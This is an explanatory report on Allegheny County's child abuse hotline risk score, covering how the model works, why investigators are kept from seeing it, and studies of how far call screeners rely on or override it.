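# Keeping child abuse investigators from seeing predictive risk scores, and whether it prevents influence

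## How a report of child abuse becomes a finding, and where a risk score enters

Child protection agencies in the United States receive reports of possible child abuse or neglect, decide which ones to investigate, and after an investigation decide what to do about the family. Since 2016 some agencies have used a risk score to help choose which reports to investigate. A statistical model computes the score from government records, and it ranks children by their predicted chance of removal from home. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, was the first place to use one, and its Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is still in service. The county shows the score to the hotline staff who choose which reports to investigate but hides it from the investigators who visit the family, so that investigators judge what they find in the home without a prediction already in mind.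 Hiding the score may not remove its effect, because hotline staff have already used it to help choose which families the investigators meet.

### From a phone call to a court order

Agencies call an incoming report a referral. They either screen it in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. In federal fiscal year 2024, agencies nationwide received 4.365 million referrals and screened in 47.1 percent of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the government's annual statistics. They found that 532,228 children were victims of maltreatment. One referral can name several children, so the number of victims is not a share of the number of referrals. Some screened-in families get a milder "alternative response" instead of an investigation, which Child Welfare Information Gateway's *How the Child Welfare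 System Works* describes as an option when the risk looks low.

The call screener is the worker who takes or reviews the referral. According to Child Welfare Information Gateway, reports are usually screened out because they contain too little information to follow up or because the situation doesn't meet the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect.

Pennsylvania adds a sorting step before that. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), two of whom helped build the AFST, describe the whole sequence for Allegheny County in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. State staff first divide referrals by the type of allegation. Allegations of abuse, as state law defines it, go under Child Protective Services (CPS), and the county must investigate every one. Most other allegations concern neglect and go under General Protective Services (GPS),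 where the county may choose whether to investigate. The model scores both kinds of referral, but the county uses the score only to decide which GPS referrals to investigate. GPS accounted for 11,751 of the 15,768 referrals that reached the county in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

For a GPS referral, the screener has the caller's account and the county's Data Warehouse, a database that links records from child welfare, the jail, juvenile probation and other services. The screener checks names, adds other members of the household, reads each person's records, and runs the score. This typically takes 30 to 60 minutes. The screener then makes a recommendation, and a supervisor makes the decision after seeing the same material and score.

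If the supervisor screens the referral in, a different worker investigates. The investigator visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, may collect medical information, and must finish within 60 days of the report. The investigation leads to a decision on whether maltreatment occurred, whether to open a case, or whether to seek the child's removal. States use different terms for the findings. The flowchart in the National Governors Association's *A child's journey through the child-welfare system* (2019) uses "substantiated" or "founded" for a confirmed allegation and "unsubstantiated" or "unfounded" for an unconfirmed one. In Allegheny County, the investigator and the investigator's own supervisor also decide whether to accept the family for service, the county's term for opening a case. An open case can mean monitoring by a social worker or services that the family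 may or may not be free to refuse.

To remove a child, the agency files a petition, and a judge decides whether the child goes into out-of-home care, orders visits and services, and may appoint a lawyer for the child, according to the Center for Justice Innovation's (2022) outline for families. In Allegheny County, the judge has no access to the risk score. Families and their attorneys are not allowed to know it either, the Associated Press reported in 2022.

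### How the model produces a number

The AFST has gone through several versions. To build the second, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*) started with 82,211 historical records, each pairing one child with one referral made between April 2010 and July 2014. They kept the 45,801 records in which the county had screened the child in, and noted whether each child was placed outside the home within two years. For each record, they also had 451 facts about the child, the family and the alleged perpetrator at the time of the call. They used about 70 percent of the records to fit the model and the rest to test it.

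The fitting method, called LASSO, gives every predictor a weight and penalises the total size of the weights, so that predictors which add little end up with a weight of zero. In the AFST, 126 predictors survived. In outline the model computes

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂₆x₁₂₆

where each x is a fact about the family, each b is its weight, and a larger z means a higher predicted chance of removal. Many of the predictors are traces of earlier contact with the agency: how many referrals named the child in the last 90 or 365 days, how many allegations the agency confirmed, how many cases it opened, how often the child has been in placement. Others are a parent's months in the county jail, the mother's education when the child was born, the local poverty rate, and the type of allegation in the current call. Race is not among them, though the county's FAQ concedes that some of the predictors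 correlate with it.

In the last step, the developers ranked the predictions and divided them into 20 bands, each holding five percent of the child-referral records. A child with a score of 20 is in the five percent with the highest predicted chance of removal. Because the score is only a rank, a 20 does not mean that removal is certain, or that it is twice as likely as at 10.

The examples from here on use an invented family. A school nurse calls the hotline to say that Adam Novak, who is nine, has come in hungry three days in a row. He lives with his mother and three-year-old sister. The agency has had two referrals about the household in the past year and a half and opened no case after either, and the mother spent a month in the county jail last spring. The screener clicks a button to run the model, which gives Adam a 13 and his sister a 16, and sees only the higher score. Showing only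 the highest score pushes displayed scores up, because one high-scoring child is enough to give the whole referral a high score. The scale is built so that 15 percent of child-referral records score 18 to 20, yet Vaithianathan and colleagues put 24 percent of referrals in the county's high-risk group.

Under the rules the county described in 2024, if the highest score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software sets the decision to screen in unless a supervisor overrides it. A corresponding low-risk default applies to scores of 12 or less when every child is at least seven. The Novaks' score of 16 is between these thresholds, so the software proposes no decision and the staff decide freely. Some families get no score because the Data Warehouse has nothing on them beyond demographic details.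 In April 2017, this was the case for about one referral in ten.

Older risk tools rely on a worker filling in a short form, so two workers can reach different scores by answering the same question differently. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) point out in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* that automatically collected data remove this weakness. But a systematic error in those data may go unnoticed for a long time.

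### What the score does not measure

A risk score of 16 doesn't show whether Adam has been going hungry. The model's inputs include the type of allegation the nurse made, but not whether it is true. The score also doesn't reflect the state of the kitchen this week or a grandmother who moved in last month, unless a county database has recorded the change.

The score predicts removal rather than maltreatment, because the agency records removals and nobody has a reliable record of which children suffered abuse or neglect. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may predict how the system responds to a family and not the underlying danger to the child, and they compared scores with hospital records of injuries to test this. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score more loosely. Its current web page about the tool, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*,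 says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Removal and harm overlap, but the training data treat a child whose abuse investigators missed as a child to whom nothing happened.

The county argues in its 2019 FAQ that placement is "reasonably independent" of the child welfare agency because a judge decides it and parents, children and the county all have attorneys. This is only partly convincing, because the judge rules on cases the agency brings, and the agency brings them largely based on what its investigators found. The model therefore learned partly from investigators' past decisions. Those decisions also affect later scores. Confirmed allegations and opened cases are predictors, so whatever the investigator decides about the Novaks this month will go into the family's score the next time somebody calls about them.

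### Four routes from the score to the investigator

The firewall between screeners and investigators is the rule that investigators may not see the risk score, together with the system permissions that enforce it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services argues in an April 2024 paper that the score has no effect on whether investigators and caseworkers find maltreatment, accept a family for service or seek a removal, because they never see it. Rittenhouse and colleagues are more cautious. They write that later decisions "should not be directly affected", but that removals may still change indirectly because the tool alters the mix of referrals that reach an investigator. A score might influence a determination in at least four ways, and the firewall is designed to block only one of them.

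The firewall blocks only disclosure. Without it, the investigator might drive to the Novaks' flat knowing that the score was 16. The fridge is nearly empty. It is Thursday, and the mother says she gets paid on Friday. An investigator who hadn't seen the score might check her story and accept it. One who had seen it might already expect a dangerous home, take her explanation for an excuse, and call the neighbour who complained last year before calling the children's doctor. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. Direct influence occurs when knowing the score changes a determination in this way. The other effects described below are indirect influence, which changes what investigators decide, or whom they decide about, without their knowing the score.

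Selection happens earlier and requires no bias from the investigator. Suppose that without a score, the supervisor would have attributed the nurse's call to a bad week and closed it, but because the score is 16, the supervisor sends an investigator to the Novaks. The investigator doesn't know the score and judges the home as she would any other. Yet if she opens a case, the score is one of its causes, since a referral that the agency screens out cannot lead to a determination. Hiding the score after the screening decision cannot undo this. This influence is not necessarily a defect, because the county bought the tool to steer investigations towards some families and away from others.

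Selection produces a composition effect, in which average findings change because investigators meet different families, even though they judge each family as before. In a made-up example, investigators open a case for 60 percent of families with serious problems and 20 percent of the rest. If 40 of every 100 investigated families have serious problems, investigators open 24 + 12 = 36 cases. If a score helps screeners raise that 40 to 60, the same investigators with the same standards open 36 + 8 = 44. Anyone who saw only the totals might conclude that investigators had become harsher. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) makes the reverse inference, that because investigators "remained blind to the score", a change in case openings reflects a "real change in the case-mix". Blinding rules out disclosure of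 the score as a cause, but it does not by itself show that only the case mix changed, since the score can also leave traces that influence investigators.

A trace is anything that conveys roughly what the score was without giving the number. The supervisor who screened the Novaks in might write "extensive history, please see soon" in the file, tell a colleague that the score was high, or mark the visit as urgent. In Allegheny County, screeners work in one central office and investigators in regional ones, which makes such conversations less likely but doesn't affect written notes or priorities. In 2019 the county planned to look at whether the manager who oversees investigations should have the score when setting response times and staffing. Under that arrangement, an investigator wouldn't see the number but would still know that a manager was concerned. Even the assignment itself can be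 a hint. If the complaint about the Novaks looks thin and the investigator knows that the hotline uses a model, she may guess that a high score is the reason she was sent.

Before the visit, the investigator opens the Novaks' file and reads about the two earlier referrals and the month in jail. Those same facts helped to produce the score of 16, so she may well arrive at the flat as worried as if she had seen it, and confirmation bias can follow from the file as easily as from the score. This would happen even in an agency that had no model, so strictly speaking it is not an effect of the score. But the same facts now count twice, once in picking the family for investigation and once in judging it. They also make it harder to tell whether hiding the score worked. An investigator whose findings match a score she never saw may have picked up a hint of it, or may only have read the same facts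 the model used. For the same reason, her agreement is weaker support for the score than it appears.

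## Allegheny County's rule that investigators may not see the score

Before launching the AFST in August 2016, Allegheny County had to decide whether investigators should see the score, and it decided they should not. *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017), the developers' first technical report on the tool, mentions "considerable debate and discussion" on the point but does not record who argued what. The county's reasons are scattered across several documents, and it explained some much more fully than others.

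### What the rule covers

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services stated in its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) that only the call screener and the call screening supervisor have access to the score. Investigators cannot open it once a referral reaches them, and neither can the courts. In its April 2019 FAQ, the department called this a "conservative approach" and wrote that it allowed "no exceptions".

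The rule depends on system permissions and on what staff tell each other. Screeners run the model inside the county's electronic case management system, and the county keeps the results for quality checks and evaluation. Vaithianathan and colleagues report that, at a three-hour training session before the launch, trainers told screeners and senior child welfare staff not to share scores when discussing a referral with workers who might later investigate it. A screener who follows this instruction won't tell a colleague that a family scored 16, but she may still say that the family's history worries her, a view she could have formed from the records alone.

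In 2017 screening and investigation were also less separate than the rule suggests. The hotline sent some screened-in referrals to one of five regional offices, but the intake office kept others and investigated them close to the staff who had seen the score. The hotline could also order a field screen, a visit to the family before anyone decides whether to investigate. County policy required one when the allegations affected a child of three or younger, as they might in the Novaks' case. In the developers' flowchart, this visit comes after the screener has run the model, so the first person to look in the Novaks' fridge may already know the score, and the investigator may later read that person's notes.

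Overrides could also reveal to investigators that a family had a high score. A supervisor who screens out a referral under the high-risk protocol must write down why. If a supervisor had done this for an earlier call about the Novaks, an investigator who read the note a year later would know that the family had once scored at least 18. The county's FAQ restricts access to the score but does not mention who may read these notes.

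In an April 2024 paper, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services concluded that because investigators never see the score, it "does not affect" their determinations. This is true only of direct influence. In the same paper, the county credits the tool with changing which referrals staff investigate, and cites research estimating that the tool narrowed the gap in removals between Black and white children. If that estimate is right, the tool affected removals, even if the staff who sought them didn't know the score.

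### The case for hiding the score

The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County DHS using algorithm to assist in child welfare screening* (2017) gives the plainest account of the rule's purpose, saying that the county withholds the score from investigators "so as not to bias them". The wording is the reporter's, and the article quotes no official on this point. County trainers came close to giving the same reason. They specifically emphasized confirmation bias when they explained the policy, and the ban on sharing scores was one of their key points.

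The argument from bias is strongest when it rests on the investigator's unique role in gathering facts. By visiting the home, she can find a mistake the score led a screener to make. But if the score misleads the investigator herself, she may never collect the facts that would reveal the mistake, because she doesn't ring the children's doctor or ask when the mother's wages arrive. Her supervisor and a judge will then work largely from what she collected. A low score could also mislead her. If the Novaks had scored 4, an investigator who knew it might have accepted the mother's explanation on the doorstep and left without seeing the kitchen.

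The county was more explicit about stigma. Before the launch, it commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at the University of California, Berkeley. It published their review and its own reply in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). Dare and Gambrill argue that a family labelled high-risk may carry a burden for something it never does, that other people may misunderstand the label, and that the burden itself may make harm more likely. In the Novaks' case, the mother might notice that the investigator already distrusts her, stop answering the door, and lose help she might have accepted.

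This burden would fall more heavily on Black families, because investigators who saw the scores would more often know of a high score before meeting them. By the end of 2017, 47 percent of Black children had received a score between 15 and 20, compared with 39 percent of white children, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

To limit stigma, Dare and Gambrill advised the county to give scores only to people who have appropriate training and need the information to protect children. The county adopted this almost word for word, restricting access to trained workers with "a direct need". But the advice does not by itself exclude investigators, who could take the same training, and Dare and Gambrill do not say to keep them out. Their main remedy for confirmation bias was training to guard against it in "professional engagement with families identified as low- or high-risk".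 This remedy seems to assume that the professionals know how the tool has classified the family.

The rule depends on whether an investigator needs the score. In training before the launch, the county told screeners that scores do not show whether the allegations justify opening a case or confirming maltreatment. On that view, an investigator doesn't need the score, because a forecast of whether a child will be removed from home within two years cannot establish whether the child is going hungry now. Yet Vaithianathan and colleagues write that a formal investigation has two purposes, to determine whether maltreatment occurred and whether there is "potential for future harm". A forecast might help with the second. This argument for hiding the score is therefore stronger while the investigator establishes the facts than when she and her supervisor decide whether to open a case.

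Training may also be a weaker safeguard than the county's policy assumes. In a follow-up survey in February 2017, 94 percent of responding screeners reported that they understood what the score predicted. But according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary of their 2022 interviews, Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. If trained screeners had trouble interpreting the score, untrained investigators would probably do worse. That is a reason to limit who sees the score, but it also casts doubt on how well those who do see it meet the county's own condition.

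The rule is also meant to keep the investigation as an independent check on the tool. Dare and Gambrill rely on such a check when they discuss racial bias in the data. They contrast the AFST with predictive policing, in which records of past stops can lead officers to stop the same people again. They argue that a high AFST score instead leads to a home visit intended to find out the family's actual risk. In its reply, the county similarly said that an investigation gathers more information and can "confirm or deny" that a family should receive services.

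This defence of the tool works only if investigators are free to disagree with it. Suppose that 30 of 100 families with high scores have no serious problem. Investigators who don't know the scores might wrongly open cases on 20 percent of those 30, or six families. If knowing the scores raised that share to 40 percent, they would wrongly open twelve. The six additional mistakes would appear to confirm the tool's warnings. Neither the ethical review nor the county's reply argues that the value of an independent investigation means the score must be hidden, so that conclusion is a short inference.

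The remaining worry is that the predictions could be self-fulfilling. An investigator who sees a high score might be more willing to seek the child's removal. If the judge agrees, the removal goes into the county's records as a correct prediction. When developers later train a new version of the model on those records, it may give more weight to the facts that raised the score.

The developers tried to limit the hotline's part in this loop. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, 13 percent of children whom the hotline screened in between March 2010 and April 2014 were in foster care at some point in the next two years, compared with 5 percent of those it screened out. A model fitted to both groups would have learned partly whom screeners had chosen to investigate, so the developers had the model predict removal among children who had been screened in. Investigators' judgement still helped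 to produce the removals in the data, but hiding the score at least keeps new predictions from swaying that judgement directly.

The county has acknowledged this danger, though only in general terms. In its April 2019 FAQ, it wrote that any wider use of the score risked "reinforcing our own system behavior". The version of the model it had just introduced was not yet affected, because Vaithianathan and colleagues observed outcomes for that version only until 31 July 2016, and the tool went into service in August. No removal in their data could have followed from a live score, but a version fitted to later removals could include some that did.

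The developers also compared the scores with an outcome that investigators do not decide. Using hospital records, they found that the odds of a later visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals. For injuries of any kind, the ratio was 1.73. As a check, they also looked at cancer, which should have no link to the score. The ratio was 1.23 across all children, which could be chance, but 1.68 among children who were not Black, which probably was not. The injury results are evidence that the score measures more than the agency's own habits, but the cancer result suggests that it may also pick up something besides abuse, such as poorer health or more frequent hospital use.

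The county also argues that judges decide removals. The developers' 2017 report emphasizes the workers' role instead, treating a placement as evidence that child protection workers were worried enough about a child that "they physically removed him or her from the home". A judge can refuse a removal when the evidence is weak, which limits how far a biased investigator can take a case. But judges do not decide whether to open cases, which happens far more often than removal.

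### Would investigators lean towards the score?

The arguments about bias, independence and self-fulfilling predictions all assume that an investigator who saw the score would shift their judgment towards it. The founding documents offer little direct evidence for this. Dare and Gambrill write that confirmation biases are common and refer to research on decision-making in the helping professions, but they describe no experiment in which child abuse investigators judged the same family with and without a score. The assumption is plausible, but the size of the effect matters. If seeing the score would barely change investigators' judgments, hiding it would prevent little harm and might withhold something useful.

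Some forensic laboratories do something similar. A fingerprint examiner who knows that a suspect has confessed may be readier to see a match, so these laboratories withhold such details until the examiner has recorded a judgement. The method suits fingerprints because an examiner can compare two prints without knowing about a confession. An investigator does need to know about the earlier referrals to the Novaks, since a third report of hunger may mean something different from a first. The county therefore can't sensibly hide most of the history from which the model computed the score. But hiding the score can remove the apparent authority of a single figure that a computer has produced from hundreds of records.

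A score might also correct a bias. Dare and Gambrill suggest that the AFST could help professionals avoid confirmation bias "more effectively", because the existing ways of judging families carry the same danger. For example, an investigator who likes Adam's mother might begin to see everything in the flat in a good light, and a high score might make her check the cupboards again. Whether disclosure would help or harm depends on which error is more common without it, and on whether investigators would treat the score as a reason to look harder or as an answer.

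### The county's own doubts about the rule

By April 2019 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services was considering whether to relax the rule. Its 2018 FAQ had stated the restriction without qualification, but the new edition added that the department was considering "the value and appropriateness of changing this policy". The department still thought the original decision had been right, but it wrote that "far too many high-risk cases" were either not accepted for service or not given the right priority afterwards.

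Between December 2016 and November 2018, the tool labelled its highest-risk referrals "mandatory screen-in", although supervisors could override the label. According to the county's figures, investigators accepted 45 percent of the referrals they investigated in this group for service, and the rest ended without a case.

This is a problem if the score was right and the investigators were wrong. In its complaint, the county judges the investigators' decisions by the score. But if the investigation is a check on the tool, some of those referrals were rightly closed despite their high scores. A high score is also far from a certain forecast. In the developers' 2017 test data, only 36 percent of the children with the top 7 percent of scores went into foster care within two years. A family can need help even if its children wouldn't be removed, and some of the closed referrals were surely mistakes,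 but we can't tell how many from the acceptance rate alone.

Another explanation in the same FAQ is that many of the children with the highest scores are older, and screening staff often don't see abuse or neglect in the complaints about them. The model rates them as high-risk because of their long history with the agency and other services. The county pointed to hospital data showing that these young people face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury, and suggested finding them support outside the child welfare system. An investigator who declines to open a case on such a teenager may have understood the danger and concluded that a child welfare case is the wrong response.

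From spring 2019, the county planned to explore four wider uses of the score. They would have weakened the firewall to very different degrees.

The mildest option was to use scores to help select cases for quality assurance reviews. If reviewers looked at the Novaks' case after the investigator had reached her decision, her judgement would remain independent, and a reviewer could still catch a mistake. But if reviews took place during investigations, and the investigator knew that high scores led to reviews, she could infer from a review roughly what the score was.

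One proposal was to let the manager who oversees investigations use the score when setting response times and staffing. This could help a manager with ten new referrals decide which to send someone to first, but an urgent assignment would give the investigator a clue to the score.

Giving the score to investigative supervisors would go further. The county's stated aim was to "ensure due diligence on high-risk cases". In the Novaks' case, the supervisor might ask whether anyone had spoken to the children's doctor, which is a good question whatever the score. But the supervisor also helps decide whether to open a case, so one of the two people deciding would know the score. The supervisor could influence the investigator without mentioning the score, by sending her back to the family with more questions. If supervisors did this only when scores were high, investigators would search harder for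 evidence against high-scoring families and would probably find more of it.

The county also asked whether the score could replace the risk assessment that the state requires. This could have been the biggest change, because the prediction would have become part of the investigation itself, leaving little for a firewall to protect.

The FAQ presents these plans as undecided. The county wrote that it would weigh the benefits for children against the risk of giving one approach "undue weight" and consult experts and community leaders.

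The county's April 2024 paper does not report what the county decided about the four proposals. It lists future tasks, none of which would give investigators the score: a training module on the tool, feedback for screeners who override it, a clearer display that might show several scores, and more evaluation.

Acceptance rates don't show whether scores influence investigators either. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) compared children referred before the tool existed with children referred between October 2019 and March 2021. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it found that the chance of acceptance after a GPS investigation had fallen by 8 percentage points, although the investigated children had higher scores on average. Acceptance also fell for abuse referrals, which the county must investigate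 whatever the score, so other policy changes may explain part of the drop. The pandemic makes the two periods harder still to compare. The county may have started using scores to push more high-risk cases into services, but the overall rate shows no sign of it.

### Whether the rule still holds

The rule was in force in April 2024, when the Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote that "neither the assigned investigator nor any caseworker ever sees the AFST score". This wording is narrower than the 2018 rule, which let only screeners and their supervisors see the score. It does not mention managers, investigative supervisors or quality reviewers, so the statement would still be true if the county had adopted some of the 2019 proposals. But the paper was about something else, so the difference may equally be one of phrasing.

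An April 2026 copy of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services web page about the tool states that the score "is not shared beyond call screening" and plays no part in investigative decisions. But the page's text is undated, and parts of it are old. It still refers to a "mandatory screen in" threshold, a label from the first version of the tool, which the county retired in November 2018. The sentence about sharing may be just as old, so it is only weak evidence of practice in 2026.

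By October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services had replaced the page with a shorter one that omits both the sentence and the explanation of what happens at the highest scores. The new page describes the AFST as a tool for "call screeners and supervisors" who decide how to respond to reports. That description is consistent with the old rule, and nothing on the page indicates that investigators may now see the score. The April 2024 paper is therefore still the strongest evidence about the rule, and the missing sentence is no reason to think the county has abandoned it.

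## How far the score moves Allegheny's call screeners

Allegheny's investigators do not see the score, but the call screeners and supervisors who decide which families to investigate do. The score can affect the choice of families, and through it the investigators' findings, only by influencing these staff. If they ignored the score, the county would investigate the same families as it would without the tool and there would be no selection effect, while if they always followed it, the model would in practice choose the families. Studies of the hotline place its staff between these extremes, with the clearest effects among the highest scores, where the software proposes a decision.

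### What the screener sees

The screener sees a number when the score is in the middle of the scale. At the two ends, the screener sees words instead and the software sets a default decision, under the high-risk and low-risk protocols that the county described in 2024. A screener therefore can't tell an 18 from a 20 or, when the children are old enough, a 2 from a 12.

Supervisors can override both defaults and, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, "do so regularly". The high-risk default is harder to override because, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, staff need a supervisor's explicit approval to close a high-risk referral but not to investigate a low-risk one.

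The county added the low-risk default later and has since broadened it. The first version of the tool, used from August 2016 to November 2018, had only the upper default, called "mandatory screen-in". In November 2018 the county made closure the default for scores below 10 when every child was over 11, which at first covered about 4 percent of referrals. In October 2019 it raised the limit to 12 and lowered the age to seven. Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose article appeared in July 2026, list no change after that. The county's current web page doesn't describe the defaults, so it doesn't show whether they have changed since.

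### Screeners favoured high scorers before there were scores

According to the county's figures for December 2016 to November 2018, hotline staff screened in 61 percent of referrals in the "mandatory" band, 47 percent in the high band, 42 percent in the medium band and 31 percent in the low band. They screened in 23 percent of referrals that had no score.

These rates rise with the score, but they would probably do so even if nobody at the hotline had looked at it, because screeners read much the same records that the model uses. For example, staff investigated families without a score least often, without having seen a low score for them, presumably because the county held no records that might have caused concern.

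Measuring what the score adds requires knowing how often staff investigated similar families before they had it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, made this comparison for the first version of the score. They calculated the scores that referrals from January 2015 to July 2016 would have received, then compared those referrals with ones from August 2016 to December 2017. They excluded referrals that the law required the county to investigate, that involved families already under investigation, or that had no score, which left 11,802 referrals.

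The overall screen-in rate stayed at around 45 percent. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this is because the agency investigates as many families as its resources allow. But the mix of families it investigated changed. Staff screened in 58 percent of referrals with a predicted removal score of 18 or more before the tool launched and 71 percent afterwards, with a sharp rise in the month of the launch. The rate fell for low and moderate scores.

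The top-scoring families were already 13 percentage points above the average before screeners could see scores. Afterwards they were 26 points above it, so about half of the later gap existed before the tool.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how much the score affects which families investigators see. After the tool was introduced, the hotline sent investigators 71 of every 100 top-scoring referrals, up from 58. If the tool caused the whole rise, at least 13 of those 71 families, or nearly one in five, would not have been investigated without it. The investigator cannot tell which families these are. Because the total number of investigations hardly changed, fewer lower-scoring families were investigated.

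It is less certain that the tool caused the whole rise. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no change in county policy or in the kinds of calls around the launch. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, are more doubtful. They mention several changes in practice and policy around that time, including amendments to Pennsylvania's child protection law that took effect at the end of 2014. Those amendments came too early to explain a jump in August 2016, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

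### When the tool displayed the wrong score

A software fault gave De-Arteaga and colleagues another way to test reliance. Early in the first version's use, some of the database queries that should have fetched a family's history returned zeros, and the tool used those zeros to compute the score it displayed. If this had happened to the Novaks, the score would have left out the two earlier referrals and the month in jail, and the screener might have seen a 9 instead of a 16. The records were intact, and she could still have read them in the county's database.

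De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from the correct data. For each referral, they then had a displayed score, which the screener saw, and a corrected score, which the screener should have seen. The two were usually equal or close, but sometimes far apart.

If screeners had simply obeyed the display, the corrected score would have made no difference among referrals that displayed the same number. In fact it made a large difference:

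- Where the display read 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent of the referrals whose corrected score was higher than the displayed one, and around 30 percent of the others.
- Staff screened in 66 percent of all referrals that displayed the mandatory label, but 57 percent of those that displayed it by mistake.
- Among referrals that should have had the label, staff screened in about the same share whatever the display showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

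This is good evidence against automation bias, the habit of following a machine's recommendation despite contradictory information, but weaker evidence that screeners recognised wrong scores. A screener who reads about the jail term and decides to investigate the Novaks makes the same decision whether she spotted an error in the score of 9 or ignored the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of the result to the staff's continued access to the records. They also suggest that staff might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score.

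The mandatory label probably still influenced some decisions. Before the tool, staff screened in 58 percent of the families who would have qualified for the label and 45 percent of all families, so they must have screened in fewer than 45 percent of those who would not have qualified. Once the tool was in use, they screened in 57 percent of the families it labeled by mistake. Many of these families were probably just short of the threshold, which would explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

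Screeners were also better at compensating for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Outside the highest band, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear tendency to discount an inflated score. Inflated scores matter more for the firewall. A score that is too low has no effect if the screener ignores it, but if she accepts one that is too high, an investigator visits a family because of a database fault, and the firewall keeps the investigator from learning that the score contributed to the visit.

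The last of the three results suggests that the display made no difference for top-scoring families, yet in the earlier comparison their screen-in rate rose by 13 points when the display arrived. Very wrong scores may have been too rare to give a reliable rate. Another possible explanation is that investigations led to higher corrected scores for some families. Some scores changed on recalculation because the county had since updated its information, for instance about who the alleged perpetrator was, and it could have learned such things by investigating. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such updates affected the scores less than the fault did.

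They also raise the question of whether people who learned the job with the tool would read the records as carefully as the screeners of 2016 and 2017, who had learned to judge referrals from them without a score. That question has become more pressing since, because anyone who joined the hotline after August 2016 has never screened without the tool.

### Why screeners overrode the score

In July 2021, when a later version of the tool was in use, Cheng and colleagues watched hotline staff at work and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. In the referrals they describe, the score sometimes had little influence on the decision.

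In one case, a friend had reported a single mother of four for using drugs and neglecting the children. The tool gave a score of 11, which the screener considered low. But some of the children were young, one had been truant the month before, and some had serious dental problems. The screener recommended an investigation because of the combination, and said one or two of these facts alone would not have been enough.

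In another case, the tool showed the low-risk protocol for a mother who was allegedly withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The agency had received a similar report before. The screener thought the allegation was serious and planned to override the default.

The score could also be too high for the situation. One family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times and had several earlier referrals, so the screener predicted a high score before running the tool, which gave a 20. But the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no use in an investigation and wanted to close the referral. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, describes another screener who dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant to the current situation and checked the criminal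 and medical records only for signs of drug abuse.

In most of these decisions, screeners wanted to know whether the child was safe at present. They asked callers whether there was food in the fridge and whether the children had sheets on their beds. The model instead predicts the risk of removal within two years, which one screener said had "very little to do with immediate safety". A screener's decision can therefore differ from the score without either being wrong about the family.

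Some of the reasons for overriding the score were less sound. Six screeners and three supervisors said that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public systems, and too low if they had little. This worry is reasonable because the model relies heavily on agency records. But one screener said that being on welfare raised a family's score, although the county had removed public benefits from the model in 2018. Another said that the tool ignored the allegation, although the type of allegation was among the second version's predictors. These screeners were partly correcting for faults that the model they were using may not have had.

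Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) studied the same hotline in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. According to the county's own summary of their findings, screeners used the details of an allegation to build an account of what was going on in the family, and relied on the score or overruled it accordingly. But some felt pressure to follow the tool's recommendations, and some were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback. A few reran the model with slightly different data to try to work out how it calculated scores.

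This sort of pressure matters for which referrals reach investigators. A screener persuaded by a high score has at least concluded that the family needs a visit. But if a screener leaves the default in place only because overriding it is a nuisance, the investigator may receive a referral that nobody at the hotline thought was worth investigating.

### The county's reading of the evidence

The county finds these studies reassuring. Its 2024 review says that screeners use the algorithm "but with caution". It concludes that the hotline has used the tool prudently and that the tool has improved decisions and outcomes.

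By every available count, supervisors closed a substantial share of the referrals that the first version labelled "mandatory", though the counts differ. The county's 61 percent screen-in rate means that they closed 39 percent, and De-Arteaga and colleagues' figure implies 34 percent. A 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues, cited in the county's review, put the share at about a quarter. Cheng and colleagues reported 21 percent of children, but this figure is the least reliable because they soon had to replace their data. In the 2018 study, screeners also rated the risk and immediate danger in each referral themselves, and decisions followed those ratings more closely than they followed the score.

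The county's review is less convincing about pressure. It reports what staff told Kawakami and colleagues, but in a section on how screeners *think* the tool is used, alongside their poor understanding of the model. The county's planned training could correct the mistaken belief about welfare benefits, but it would not make overrides any less work. Screeners who already feel pressure to agree with the tool might take the planned feedback on their overrides as more pressure.

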